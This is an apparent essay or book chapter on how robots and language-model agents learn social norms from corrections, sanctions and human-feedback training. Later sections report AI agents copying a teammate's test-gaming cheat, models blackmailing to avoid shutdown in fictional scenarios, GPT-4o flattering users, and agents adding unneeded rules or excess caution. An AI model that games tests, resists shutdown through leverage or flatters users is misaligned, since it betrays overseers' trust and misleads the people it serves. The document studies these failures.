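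The comparisons from after the intervention were slightly better for working out the goal, but those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 in one set of tests. Shuffling the moments generally made these predictions worse, so people seem to respond to how the movement develops as well as to where the arm is. Nobody has yet used the learned judgements to control a robot, so we don't know whether they would reduce how many corrections it needs.

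A robot that could predict corrections might stop just before it annoyed anyone. Karl would like this, but the robot would then receive fewer corrections and might never learn that some of its caution was unnecessary.

### When leaving the robot alone counts as approval

In most of these methods, a robot learns only when someone touches it. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also uses the time when nobody intervenes. A driver watches a self-driving car and takes over when it is about to leave the track. The car treats most of its driving before the takeover as good enough, the last moments before it as bad, and the driver's actions as something to copy.

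The method gives each action in each situation a score, where higher is worse. Good-enough actions must score no more than a threshold B, bad ones must score above B, and during a takeover the driver's action must score lower than the alternatives. In tests with simulated and real cars, the method learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about a minute of expert control.

The threshold makes this method well suited to norms, because a norm usually separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones without ranking the acceptable ones. Karl doesn't care whether Ines messages him or waits until lunch, provided she doesn't tap him on the shoulder. Similarly, the car doesn't have to find the perfect line through a corner if the driver would accept several lines without taking the wheel.

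But Spencer and colleagues assume that the driver takes over as soon as the car's behaviour stops being good enough. That is reasonable for someone watching a car that might crash. In an office where people object to only one violation in ten, the robot would record the other nine as approved. The method's basic objective is to misclassify as few moments as possible, so the nine silences would outweigh the one correction. A learner that knew how rarely people objected would favour the correction, because by the earlier calculation one correction can outweigh about two dozen silences.

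Interventions have an important advantage over demonstrations. A car that learns only by copying a good driver will eventually make a small mistake and end up somewhere the driver never went. It has no example to follow there, so it may make a larger mistake. If the driver takes over, the intervention gives the car an example of how to recover from the kind of mistake it actually makes.

### Giving way

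The same weakness appeared in an experiment on who should go first. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* describes a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle as they approach a crossing. Players lose points for changing speed, and whoever crosses first gets a 50-point bonus. If they collide, both lose their remaining points and receive a further penalty, which is larger for the pedestrian. The players can't talk and have about six seconds to settle who goes first.

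Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds. The researchers compared good rounds with bad ones and identified three principles. The outcome should become clear early, one player should yield while the other goes, and the player with the advantage in position or speed should usually go first. They wrote these principles into a language model's instructions, then trained a smaller, faster model to make the same decisions. Pairs made up of a person and the smaller model scored 43 per cent more in total than pairs of people did.

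They also trained four models to imitate the human players. None did as well as the model with the principles, and the one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on some bad rounds. The researchers suggest that it never learned how to recover when coordination began to fail. Agents that learned only from the points they scored also did poorly.

The researchers conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from four small models. The successful model didn't learn the principles from corrections either, since people had worked them out and supplied them. A fairer test of corrections would let players signal annoyance when a model cut in front of them, and compare what it learned from those signals with what the imitation models learned from the recordings.

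### Handing things over

Someone who receives an object from a robot is often too busy taking it to push the robot's arm. If the post robot hands Amara a pair of scissors blades first, she will probably take them carefully and wince. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, argues that robots should learn from such non-verbal behaviour together with explicit feedback. The dissertation *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* provides the REACT database of people's reactions and ratings over time in two kinds of interaction. It also introduces a model that learns from both the reactions and the ratings.

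Reacting takes people no extra effort, so a robot could collect reactions from someone who would never bother to correct it. But a robot learns less from a wince than from a push, because a wince shows roughly when something went wrong, while a push also shows which way to move. A robot that noticed Amara's wince would still have to work out whether she disliked the blades, the speed or not getting the stapler she had asked for. Bobu and colleagues mention a similar gap in factories, where workers may care how a robot turns an object while handing it over, but its designers programmed it to consider only the object's position.

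### One person's wishes or everyone's norm?

Most of this evidence concerns individual preferences or tasks that researchers set, not social norms. Keeping a cup away from a laptop is sensible, but nobody in the experiments held anyone else to it. Candon's work starts from the fact that people want different things from a robot. Giving way at a crossing is a social norm in everyday life, but the players in the game were earning points, and a player who cut in may have annoyed the other without seeming to do anything wrong.

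The methods for learning from pushes can't make this distinction on their own, because they infer what one person wants from what that person does. The robot makes the same update whether Karl pushes it away because he hates robots or because he is defending a rule that the whole office shares. It could keep separate weights for each person and look for what the weights have in common. Wang and Fitzgerald found that the learned judgements worked about as well for people whose corrections the model had never seen, but everyone was following the same instruction to match colours, so some agreement was to be expected.

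Even a rule that everyone enforces on the robot may not apply to people. Karl might push a robot away during a phone call but let Ines put a letter quietly on his desk. To test whether the rule applies to people, researchers could ask Amara, who saw Karl push the robot, whether she would have pushed it away too and whether she would have minded if Ines had brought the letter instead.

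## Can language-model agents learn an unfamiliar norm from sanctions?

Most robots that learn from a push can consider only the features their designers gave them, but language models can consider almost anything that people write about. If Karl sends an AI assistant away while he is on the phone, the assistant can consider phone calls, headphones or deadlines as possible reasons. This makes language models better candidates for learning office norms, but also harder to test, because they may already have read about the norm.

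### Why researchers make norms up

Suppose a language model joins Ines's office, interrupts Karl once, and from then on interrupts people wearing headphones only when the matter is urgent. Its behaviour would be the same whether it learned this norm from Karl's "No" or had already learned it from training text about offices and needed only a reminder.

Arbitrary norms rule out the second explanation. Customers in real cafés don't have to walk only on even-numbered turns, so a model that follows this rule must have learned it in the experiment. Hadfield argues that real communities also have plenty of rules whose content does nobody any direct good, and that these rules help hold the community together.

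The drawback is that a newcomer can't work out the exceptions to an arbitrary norm from its purpose, because it has none. Ines can guess that a client's call justifies an interruption because she can see what the headphones norm is for. None of the invented norms described below makes an exception for emergencies, so these experiments can't test whether a model recognises an excusable breach.

### Two hundred steps in a café

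In NormGym, Li and colleagues put a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has to reach a goal, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Any agent that breaks the hidden norm gets a red X for one step. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. The other agents know the norm, except for one that ignores it, so the newcomer can see violations as well as compliance.

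The 50 norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, such as a ban on leaving through the left door. Procedure norms restrict how or when they may move. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag. Allocation norms divide up doors, seats and space, for example by requiring agents in orange shirts to leave on the left and agents in green to leave at the bottom.

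After 200 steps, the newcomer goes through new episodes guided only by its final written belief about the norm. The researchers call it joint success when the newcomer completes both goals without a violation. The table shows how often this happened in new episodes in the same café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
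| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt per norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The models mostly transferred what they learned to new settings, and Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time in places it had never seen, such as a library or a bank. Four smaller open models scored at most 4 per cent overall, but they also often failed to reach a seat or find the door, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they learn norms.

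For the human figure, Li and colleagues reported only the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. The result shows that people can learn most of these norms, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but the average participant may have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

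The models' scores may also be out of date already, because the researchers did not test the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best model tested scored more than twice as high as the third best, so it would be unwise to treat 55 per cent as a limit on what language models can do.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The newcomer wrote down what it believed the norm was at every step, and the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to score how close that belief was to the actual norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving red marks. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching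 others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must keep more than six squares away from agents of another group. It kept this conclusion for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without getting a red mark. Even if only one violation in ten drew a mark, the chance of 173 going unmarked would be about one in 80 million. The model revised its conclusion only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

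Part of this asymmetry may come from how Li and colleagues set up the newcomer's memory. It held a log of the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones on which the newcomer had received a penalty. The log recorded where the other agents had stood but not whether they had received a mark. The newcomer also got written notice of its own penalties but had to spot other agents' marks in a picture.

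The models apparently got most of what they learned from corrections, but they could see the other agents the whole time and may have used what they saw to interpret their own penalties. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that corrections alone are enough. To test that, the researchers would have to hide the other agents. They couldn't do this for the norms about queues, because a newcomer can't join a queue it can't see.

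The newcomer also had more help than most newcomers get. Li and colleagues told it that a red X meant somebody had broken the group's norm, and that its job was to work out the norm. So it had little left to do to detect sanctions, the first step in normative competence.

### A learner that starts with nothing

Li and colleagues also trained simple neural networks by trial and error, starting from scratch for each norm. These networks had no training on text and no prior information about queues or doors, so they are close to the blank learner with no relevant prior. To compensate, the researchers gave them a million steps instead of 200.

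Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the familiar café but usually broke the norm on the way. When the researchers added penalties for both, the two kinds of network reached only 11 and 16 per cent of their goals. They stood still on more than half of their steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes. Joint success was only slightly higher with the penalties (8.0 and 12.7 per cent) than without them (6.7 and 8.7 per cent).

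The network behaves like the timid learner in the apple-tasting problem. Standing still seldom breaks a norm, so it is seldom penalised, but a network that stands still never learns which moves are allowed. Claude Opus 5 had only 200 steps but reached 96 per cent of its goals, presumably because it had already learned a lot about cafés and rules.

### "No response."

In Wynn and colleagues' study, the newcomer had a harder first task because nobody told it there was a norm. It joined two other models to discuss 50 difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed the hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response." The 48 norms tested included adding a smiley, staying under 30 words and writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The newcomer mostly watched at first but took part more often as the discussions went on.

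The newcomer rarely followed the norm when it had only a memory of its last ten discussions, and Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did little better. The researchers had instructed the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others seemed unwilling to talk, which suggests being friendlier rather than looking for a missing smiley. A person whose two colleagues suddenly stopped answering might well start by being nicer to them.

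Hadfield had suggested that an AI system might need a special mechanism for attending to what people punish. Wynn and colleagues tried four additions of roughly this kind, each of which uses a second model to rewrite the newcomer's messages before it sends them:

- Direct Edit rewrites a message to match transcripts of the members' conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
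- The contrastive version compares members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.
- The theory-of-mind version also guesses what each member believes the norm is.

These additions generally helped, though how much depended on the norm and the second model. Direct Edit did best on average, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time, but it uses only examples of how members talk, not sanctions. The contrastive version, which does use sanctions, learned some norms very well and others not at all. The study's best average result is therefore evidence about learning from demonstrations and does not show how much sanctions added.

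The kind of norm made a large difference too. On average, the newcomer included a required tick symbol in 79 per cent of cases, but used the word "true" exactly twice, as required, in only 6 per cent. Some of those failures may reflect miscounting rather than a failure to learn the norm. Results also varied between nonsense words. With one model, Direct Edit began messages with the required word 62 per cent of the time when it was "gramblix", but only 2 per cent when it was "zorbax".

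### Copying too much

Members of real groups also do many things that nobody requires. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless habits, such as including a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish", and found that the newcomer copied them along with the norm. The better it followed the norm, the more habits it copied. In one case, the second model correctly concluded that every message needed a lightning symbol, but also that messages needed a star, "side" and "velmish". The versions that took sanctions into account copied the habits somewhat less.

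This is hardly a failure for Direct Edit, because the researchers had told it to make messages consistent with the way members communicate. It is harder to justify in the other versions. If one member uses stars and the other doesn't, and they still talk to each other, then stars can't be compulsory.

Corrections alone can't stop over-imitation, because nobody objects to an unnecessary star. Ines could copy the office's way of hanging jackets for years without anyone telling her that she didn't have to. To find out, she would have to hang her jacket differently one day and see what happened. Wynn and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems try to determine whether the others would still have rejected a message without a particular feature.

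In a further test, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that used up much of that space, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. They told the newcomer and the second model about the limit, but the newcomer kept copying the habits. This left less room for the norm and the answer, and it did much worse at both. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the second models, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

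Wynn and colleagues contrast this with preschool children, who copy pointless actions less when they lose something by copying. The comparison is a little unfair. Children in such studies can often see that an action doesn't help achieve the goal, but in this community the norm doesn't help answer the question either. A sonnet is sillier than a lightning symbol, but a newcomer who assumed that only sensible behaviour was compulsory would have dropped both. The models could still have tried leaving out the sonnet once.

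### Why the café produced less copying

Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying the other agents. They took eight norms that the model had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still solved six of the eight perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm. In one of the two failures, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the ban on using the bottom door.

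The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Café (NormGym) | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing its own moves | Gemma 3 4B, with a second model editing its messages |
| Sanction | a red X on the offender, immediately | "No response." |
| Irrelevant behaviour | one habit, shared by all the other agents | separate habits of individual members |
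| What counted as a failure | a violation or an unfinished task | any copied habit |

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than Gemma 3 4B, and probably than the models that did the editing. The red X also made the norm easier to separate from the habit, since the newcomer got one immediately for breaking the norm but never for skipping a pause. Copying was also more attractive in some tasks than in others, because pausing after every move slows an agent down, while adding a star to a message takes almost no effort. The habits probably don't explain the difference, because a habit that everybody shares should be harder to tell from a norm than one member's quirk.

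The scoring may matter most. A newcomer in the café that paused after every move, but reached its goals in time and broke no rule, would still have scored 100 per cent, whereas in the debate one unnecessary star counted as over-imitation. NormGym's models did add many unnecessary rules to their written beliefs. About 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's written rules had no basis in the norm. In one case it correctly described how to queue, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. So the stronger models may be better at finding the real norm but not much better at discarding unnecessary rules.

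### When somebody else's act is rejected

Agents that share their work can also see how one another's attempts turn out. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed it, and only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade tricking the test, so the agents didn't have to learn a norm, but they did have to decide what to make of a sanction on another agent.

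Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34 per cent) cheated anyway. In a third experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

One likely reason is that the agents could also learn how to cheat from the record. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat was working code that passed it. Similarly, if Ines watched Karl shout at someone for opening the stationery cupboard with a paper clip, she would learn that a paper clip opens the cupboard as well as that using one is forbidden.

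Warnings worked better than rejections. In one experiment, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84 when an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule. In another, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one warning, and 2 when there were two. The warning repeated a rule already in every agent's instructions, but unlike a "rejected" label, it connected the rule to the specific faulty test.

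Models also differed greatly. Vaid found the effect of an accepted cheat in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It would therefore be too strong to say that language models in general ignore other agents' sanctions, although a model that never cheats may be following its instructions without needing the sanctions.

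### A record of failure can invite a repeat

Even when the correction concerns the model's own act, having it in the context can backfire. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on cases in which a call to a software tool, or a piece of code, had just failed. The usual practice is to add the failed attempt and the error message to the model's context and let it try again. The study measures the value of this record as

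G = log p(attempt before the failure) − log p(same attempt after the failure).

If a model learns from a failed attempt, it becomes less likely to repeat it, and G is positive. G was negative for all six models. In a comparison of four possible attempts, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the attempt had worked. This separated the effect of having the attempt in the context from the effect of learning that it had failed. The attempt's presence alone accounted for 83 per cent of the harm. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, including failed attempts.

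Adding an instruction not to repeat the attempt didn't help. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake. Replacing the attempt with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect, but such a description is closer to an explanation than to a bare "No".

In Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness, a sanction has the opposite effect and makes the offending act less likely than the alternative. If the effect found in these models occurred in Ines's office, Karl's "No" would make her more likely to tap him on the shoulder. However, the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and copied text did less harm as they got larger. Error messages also aren't social sanctions. The result is mainly a warning about very small models, and about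 logs like NormGym's that store the offending act together with the penalty.

### Corrections that nobody comes back to read

Outside the laboratory, an AI agent may never see that somebody has corrected it. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents post and reply to one another. They compared five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar topics, looking for replies that challenged what somebody had written. The challenged author returned to the discussion in 40.9 per cent of cases on Reddit and 1.2 per cent on Moltbook.

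The few agents that did return often gave a substantial answer, so they seem to have been able to respond to criticism. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could see. The model produced signs of a correction, such as an apology or a clarification, in about 41 per cent of cases when it could read the challenge. It did so in between 7 and 8 per cent of cases when it couldn't, or when it saw a related comment of the same length that challenged nothing.

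The comparison has some weaknesses. The Moltbook data cover only three weeks, soon after the site's launch, and a later check suggested that only about a fifth of the apparent challenges there were real, against two thirds on Reddit. Correcting for this narrows the ratio but doesn't remove the gap. Coming back to reply is also a poor measure of learning. If Ines reads "please message me instead" and doesn't reply, but sends a message next time, the correction has worked. To detect this kind of learning, researchers would have to follow each agent's later posts.

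Still, the forum shows that the first step of normative competence can fail for a trivial reason. An office assistant that starts each conversation with an empty memory would have a similar problem, because it would retain none of Karl's corrections from earlier conversations.

### Teaching models to use feedback

Most of these experiments tested models without further training. Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never achieved joint success. The best method, which trained it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves, raised joint success to 13.7 per cent.

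The training worked much better on the exercises themselves. Afterwards, the model could tell whether another agent's move broke an unfamiliar norm 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it usually failed to get through the café properly. It also still hardly changed its written beliefs after watching others.

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) had more success with mathematics and programming. They turned each problem into a conversation between a student model and a teacher model that had the answer or could see test results. In the more effective version, the student earned a reward only if it reached the right answer within four turns, which encouraged it to use the teacher's feedback well.

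Students trained this way kept improving over conversations of up to ten turns and came to outperform students trained on single answers. Training on mathematics also helped them use feedback on code, and vice versa. On mathematics problems whose details were given a piece at a time, success rose from 63 to 70 per cent. When Cook and colleagues first trained the student on conversations with useful questions, it became more than five times as likely to ask for clarification and guessed less often before it had the information it needed.

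The two studies' results may differ so much partly because of what the researchers rewarded. Li and colleagues trained their model on separate moments from visits to the café, so it was never rewarded for learning the norm early and using it later. They could try rewarding whole visits instead. That might not be enough for an office, though. Cook and colleagues didn't test social norms, and their teacher had privileged information and only had to help the student, whereas Karl can't define "urgent" and mainly wants to get back to his own work.

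## What does training on human feedback teach a model about norms?

The weights of Li and colleagues' newcomer didn't change while it learned its way around the café, so whatever it learned was lost with its context. Training on human feedback does change the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. Collins called this retrospective socialisation. How much it can teach a model depends on how a person's judgement reaches the model.

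### From a judgement to a habit

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version at OpenAI in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model in effect predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

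1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose an AI assistant in Ines's office has a question for Karl, who is wearing his headphones. Before training, it interrupts him nine times out of ten and otherwise sends a message. Raters who compare the two prefer the message 80 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the formula for the best policy when there are only two options. It amounts to

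new odds of interrupting = old odds × e^(−1.39γ),

where γ measures how strongly the training pursues reward relative to the penalty. The old odds are 9 to 1. With γ = 1 the assistant still interrupts 69 per cent of the time, with γ = 2 it does so 36 per cent of the time, and with γ = 4 only 3 per cent. Strong training can therefore turn a norm that a fifth of raters didn't support into one with almost no exceptions.

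The effect of training also depends on how likely the behaviour was beforehand. If the assistant would originally have sent a message once in a million times, training with γ = 4 would raise that to about once in 4,000. In practice the rate might not change at all, because raters would probably never see such a message and so could not prefer it. This kind of feedback works best on behaviour that the model already produces occasionally.

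### What a rating leaves out

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one of Ines's 50 candidate norms takes about 5.6 bits, so it requires at least six comparisons, even if each one eliminates half the remaining candidates. "Message me instead" picks out one act from everything the assistant could have done. If there were a thousand equally likely possibilities, that instruction would carry about ten bits.

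Real comparisons usually give the reward model less than one bit of information about the norm, because the answers also differ in length, tone and layout. A rater who prefers the message may just have liked its wording.

A ranking also doesn't show where acceptable behaviour ends. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The reward model can score a tap on the shoulder above a shout across the room without representing that both are wrong, whereas Karl's "No" at least marks the tap as wrong.

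Developers partly make up for this by collecting many comparisons, from which the reward model can learn what the preferred answers have in common. But the raters don't work in the office, and reading about an interruption doesn't break their concentration, so they may not notice what Karl would have minded.

### What the model knew already

Raters can start with a model that can already predict some norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate people would find behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average human judgement than any individual participant's ratings. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 per cent.

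The comparison makes the models look better than they should, because someone with an unusual opinion about eating on buses hasn't made a mistake. The models also shared systematic errors. All of them had already been trained on human feedback, so the result doesn't show how much they learned from text alone.

Predicting other people's judgements is also easier than acting on them without a reminder. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can act on them without a reminder in 550 simulated scenes. In one type of scene, the model is lost and has to ask for directions. Some of the people nearby are talking to each other, but one is free. The instructions don't mention interrupting.

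GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved the stated goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7 per cent. The table shows how often they followed the norm when the researchers added a general reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, or stated the norm itself.

| Norm | Not mentioned | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
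| Ask before taking a host's things | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Stay out of other people's bedrooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put shared tools back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the dishes you use | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| All eleven types of task | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

The two zeros are a little harsh, because both norms require something after the goal is complete, and a scene ended as soon as the model judged that it had finished. Someone who has eaten a slice of bread might reasonably wash the plate later, but walking into a bedroom is harder to excuse.

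The models seem to have learned many of these norms without detecting when they applied. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the relevant facts, such as that people were standing in a line, it followed the norms 67.1 per cent of the time, up from 21.6 per cent. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised the figure only to 24.5 per cent. However, nobody checked whether those five norms were relevant, and some of the descriptions contained strong hints, such as the one about bedrooms, which included an instruction to consider whether to go in.

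Stating the rule about interruptions also lowered the share of trials in which the models both followed it and asked for directions, from 56 per cent when nobody had mentioned the norm to 42.7 per cent. In half of all trials, they obeyed the rule but didn't get the directions they needed. Ines shows the same needless caution when she leaves Karl alone while his client is on the line.

### A new norm or a familiar one?

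If a model knows a norm but doesn't act on it, feedback may only have to select that norm from the many the model has read about. If the norm is new, feedback has to teach its content. The difference should appear in situations that nobody rated, where the model can use the exceptions it learned from text if the norm is familiar, but has only the ratings to generalize from if it is new.

To tell these apart, researchers could train one small language model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any passages about headphones, closed office doors or interrupting people at work. Both models would then receive the same 500 comparisons, none involving anything urgent. If only the model trained on the full text interrupted Karl for his client, it must have learned the exception from the text, because the feedback didn't contain it.

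Removing the passages would be difficult, because a model might still work out the exception from stories about not disturbing people in libraries or waking sleeping babies. An easier experiment would use one ordinary model and two equally complex rules, "interrupt only people without headphones" and "interrupt only people with headphones". The researchers would first give the model examples of both behaviours until it produced each equally often. If it then needed 20 comparisons to learn the first rule and 2,000 to learn the second, its earlier training on text would have made the first rule much easier to learn.

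An arbitrary norm, such as never approaching someone with a green mug, could serve as a control. If a model learned this norm almost as quickly as the first rule, it would be getting more from the feedback than the selection account suggests.

### How far the training carries

The most detailed evidence on transfer concerns more serious norms. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior in Claude 4 largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had to use tools and act on its own, it reverted to patterns learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had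 a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples by their scores from the model Anthropic used for human-feedback training worked even worse. The researchers think these scores were a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in the scenarios, which suggests that what the scoring model had learned from ratings didn't carry over well either.

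Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning cut the rate to about 3 per cent. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve the results of separate audits, so the low rate would have misled a developer who looked only at the test into thinking the problem was nearly solved.

Training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas worked better. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

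Training a model on documents about those principles and stories about AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. It is more likely that they made the model act on something it had already read many times, that blackmail is wrong, than that they taught it this from scratch.

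All this is only indirect evidence about corrections, because the model learned from examples and explanations largely written by other models. But it suggests that a model shown the right behaviour without the reasons can learn a narrow lesson, much as Ines did when one "No" taught her not to interrupt Karl.

Other results are mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on larger models. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks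 at once, which may have discouraged narrow solutions. No such benchmarks exist for a tacit norm like what counts as urgent in Ines's office.

### Why Anthropic explains its rules

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* sets firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters but otherwise mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic accepts that rules are predictable and make violations easier to spot, but objects that they don't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose.

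Anthropic also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule might learn something broader. For example, if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned to emotions, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to behave in general as if it cared more about covering itself than about the person it was talking to.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts it has learned from text. This approach relies on prior knowledge even more explicitly than training on feedback does. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching a model its specification improves how later alignment training generalises.

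Explanations should also help with the headphones norm. They help less when a norm is arbitrary, or when the people who follow it can't say why one case feels different from another.

A model can also learn a description of a character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles Hart's distinction between reporting a group's rule and accepting it, although a model's answers about its own beliefs may not be reliable.

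### Learning to please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like it.

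Suppose Ines asks the assistant whether she was wrong to tap Karl on the shoulder. It could honestly say yes and suggest a message next time, or flatter her by saying that Karl overreacted. The reward model trained on hired raters scores the honest answer 1 point higher, while the one trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the total reward is the first score plus w times the second, the honest answer leads by 1 − 2w points, so it loses when w exceeds one half.

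In this example, the ratings come from Ines, who broke the norm, while Karl, whom the norm protects, never sees the conversation. People who ask for advice about a quarrel are usually part of it, so their ratings can train a model to side with whoever is asking, even if every rating is sincere.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who got sycophantic advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated this advice as better and trusted the model more. Developers who trained a model on such ratings would therefore be rewarding advice that makes people less willing to repair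 a conflict.

Sycophancy can be measured, and Chen and colleagues treat it as one of the failures that suitable training can reduce. If a reward model has learned what most raters find pleasant instead of a local norm, the error would be harder to detect, because no benchmark would show the difference.

### Whose judgement, and from when?

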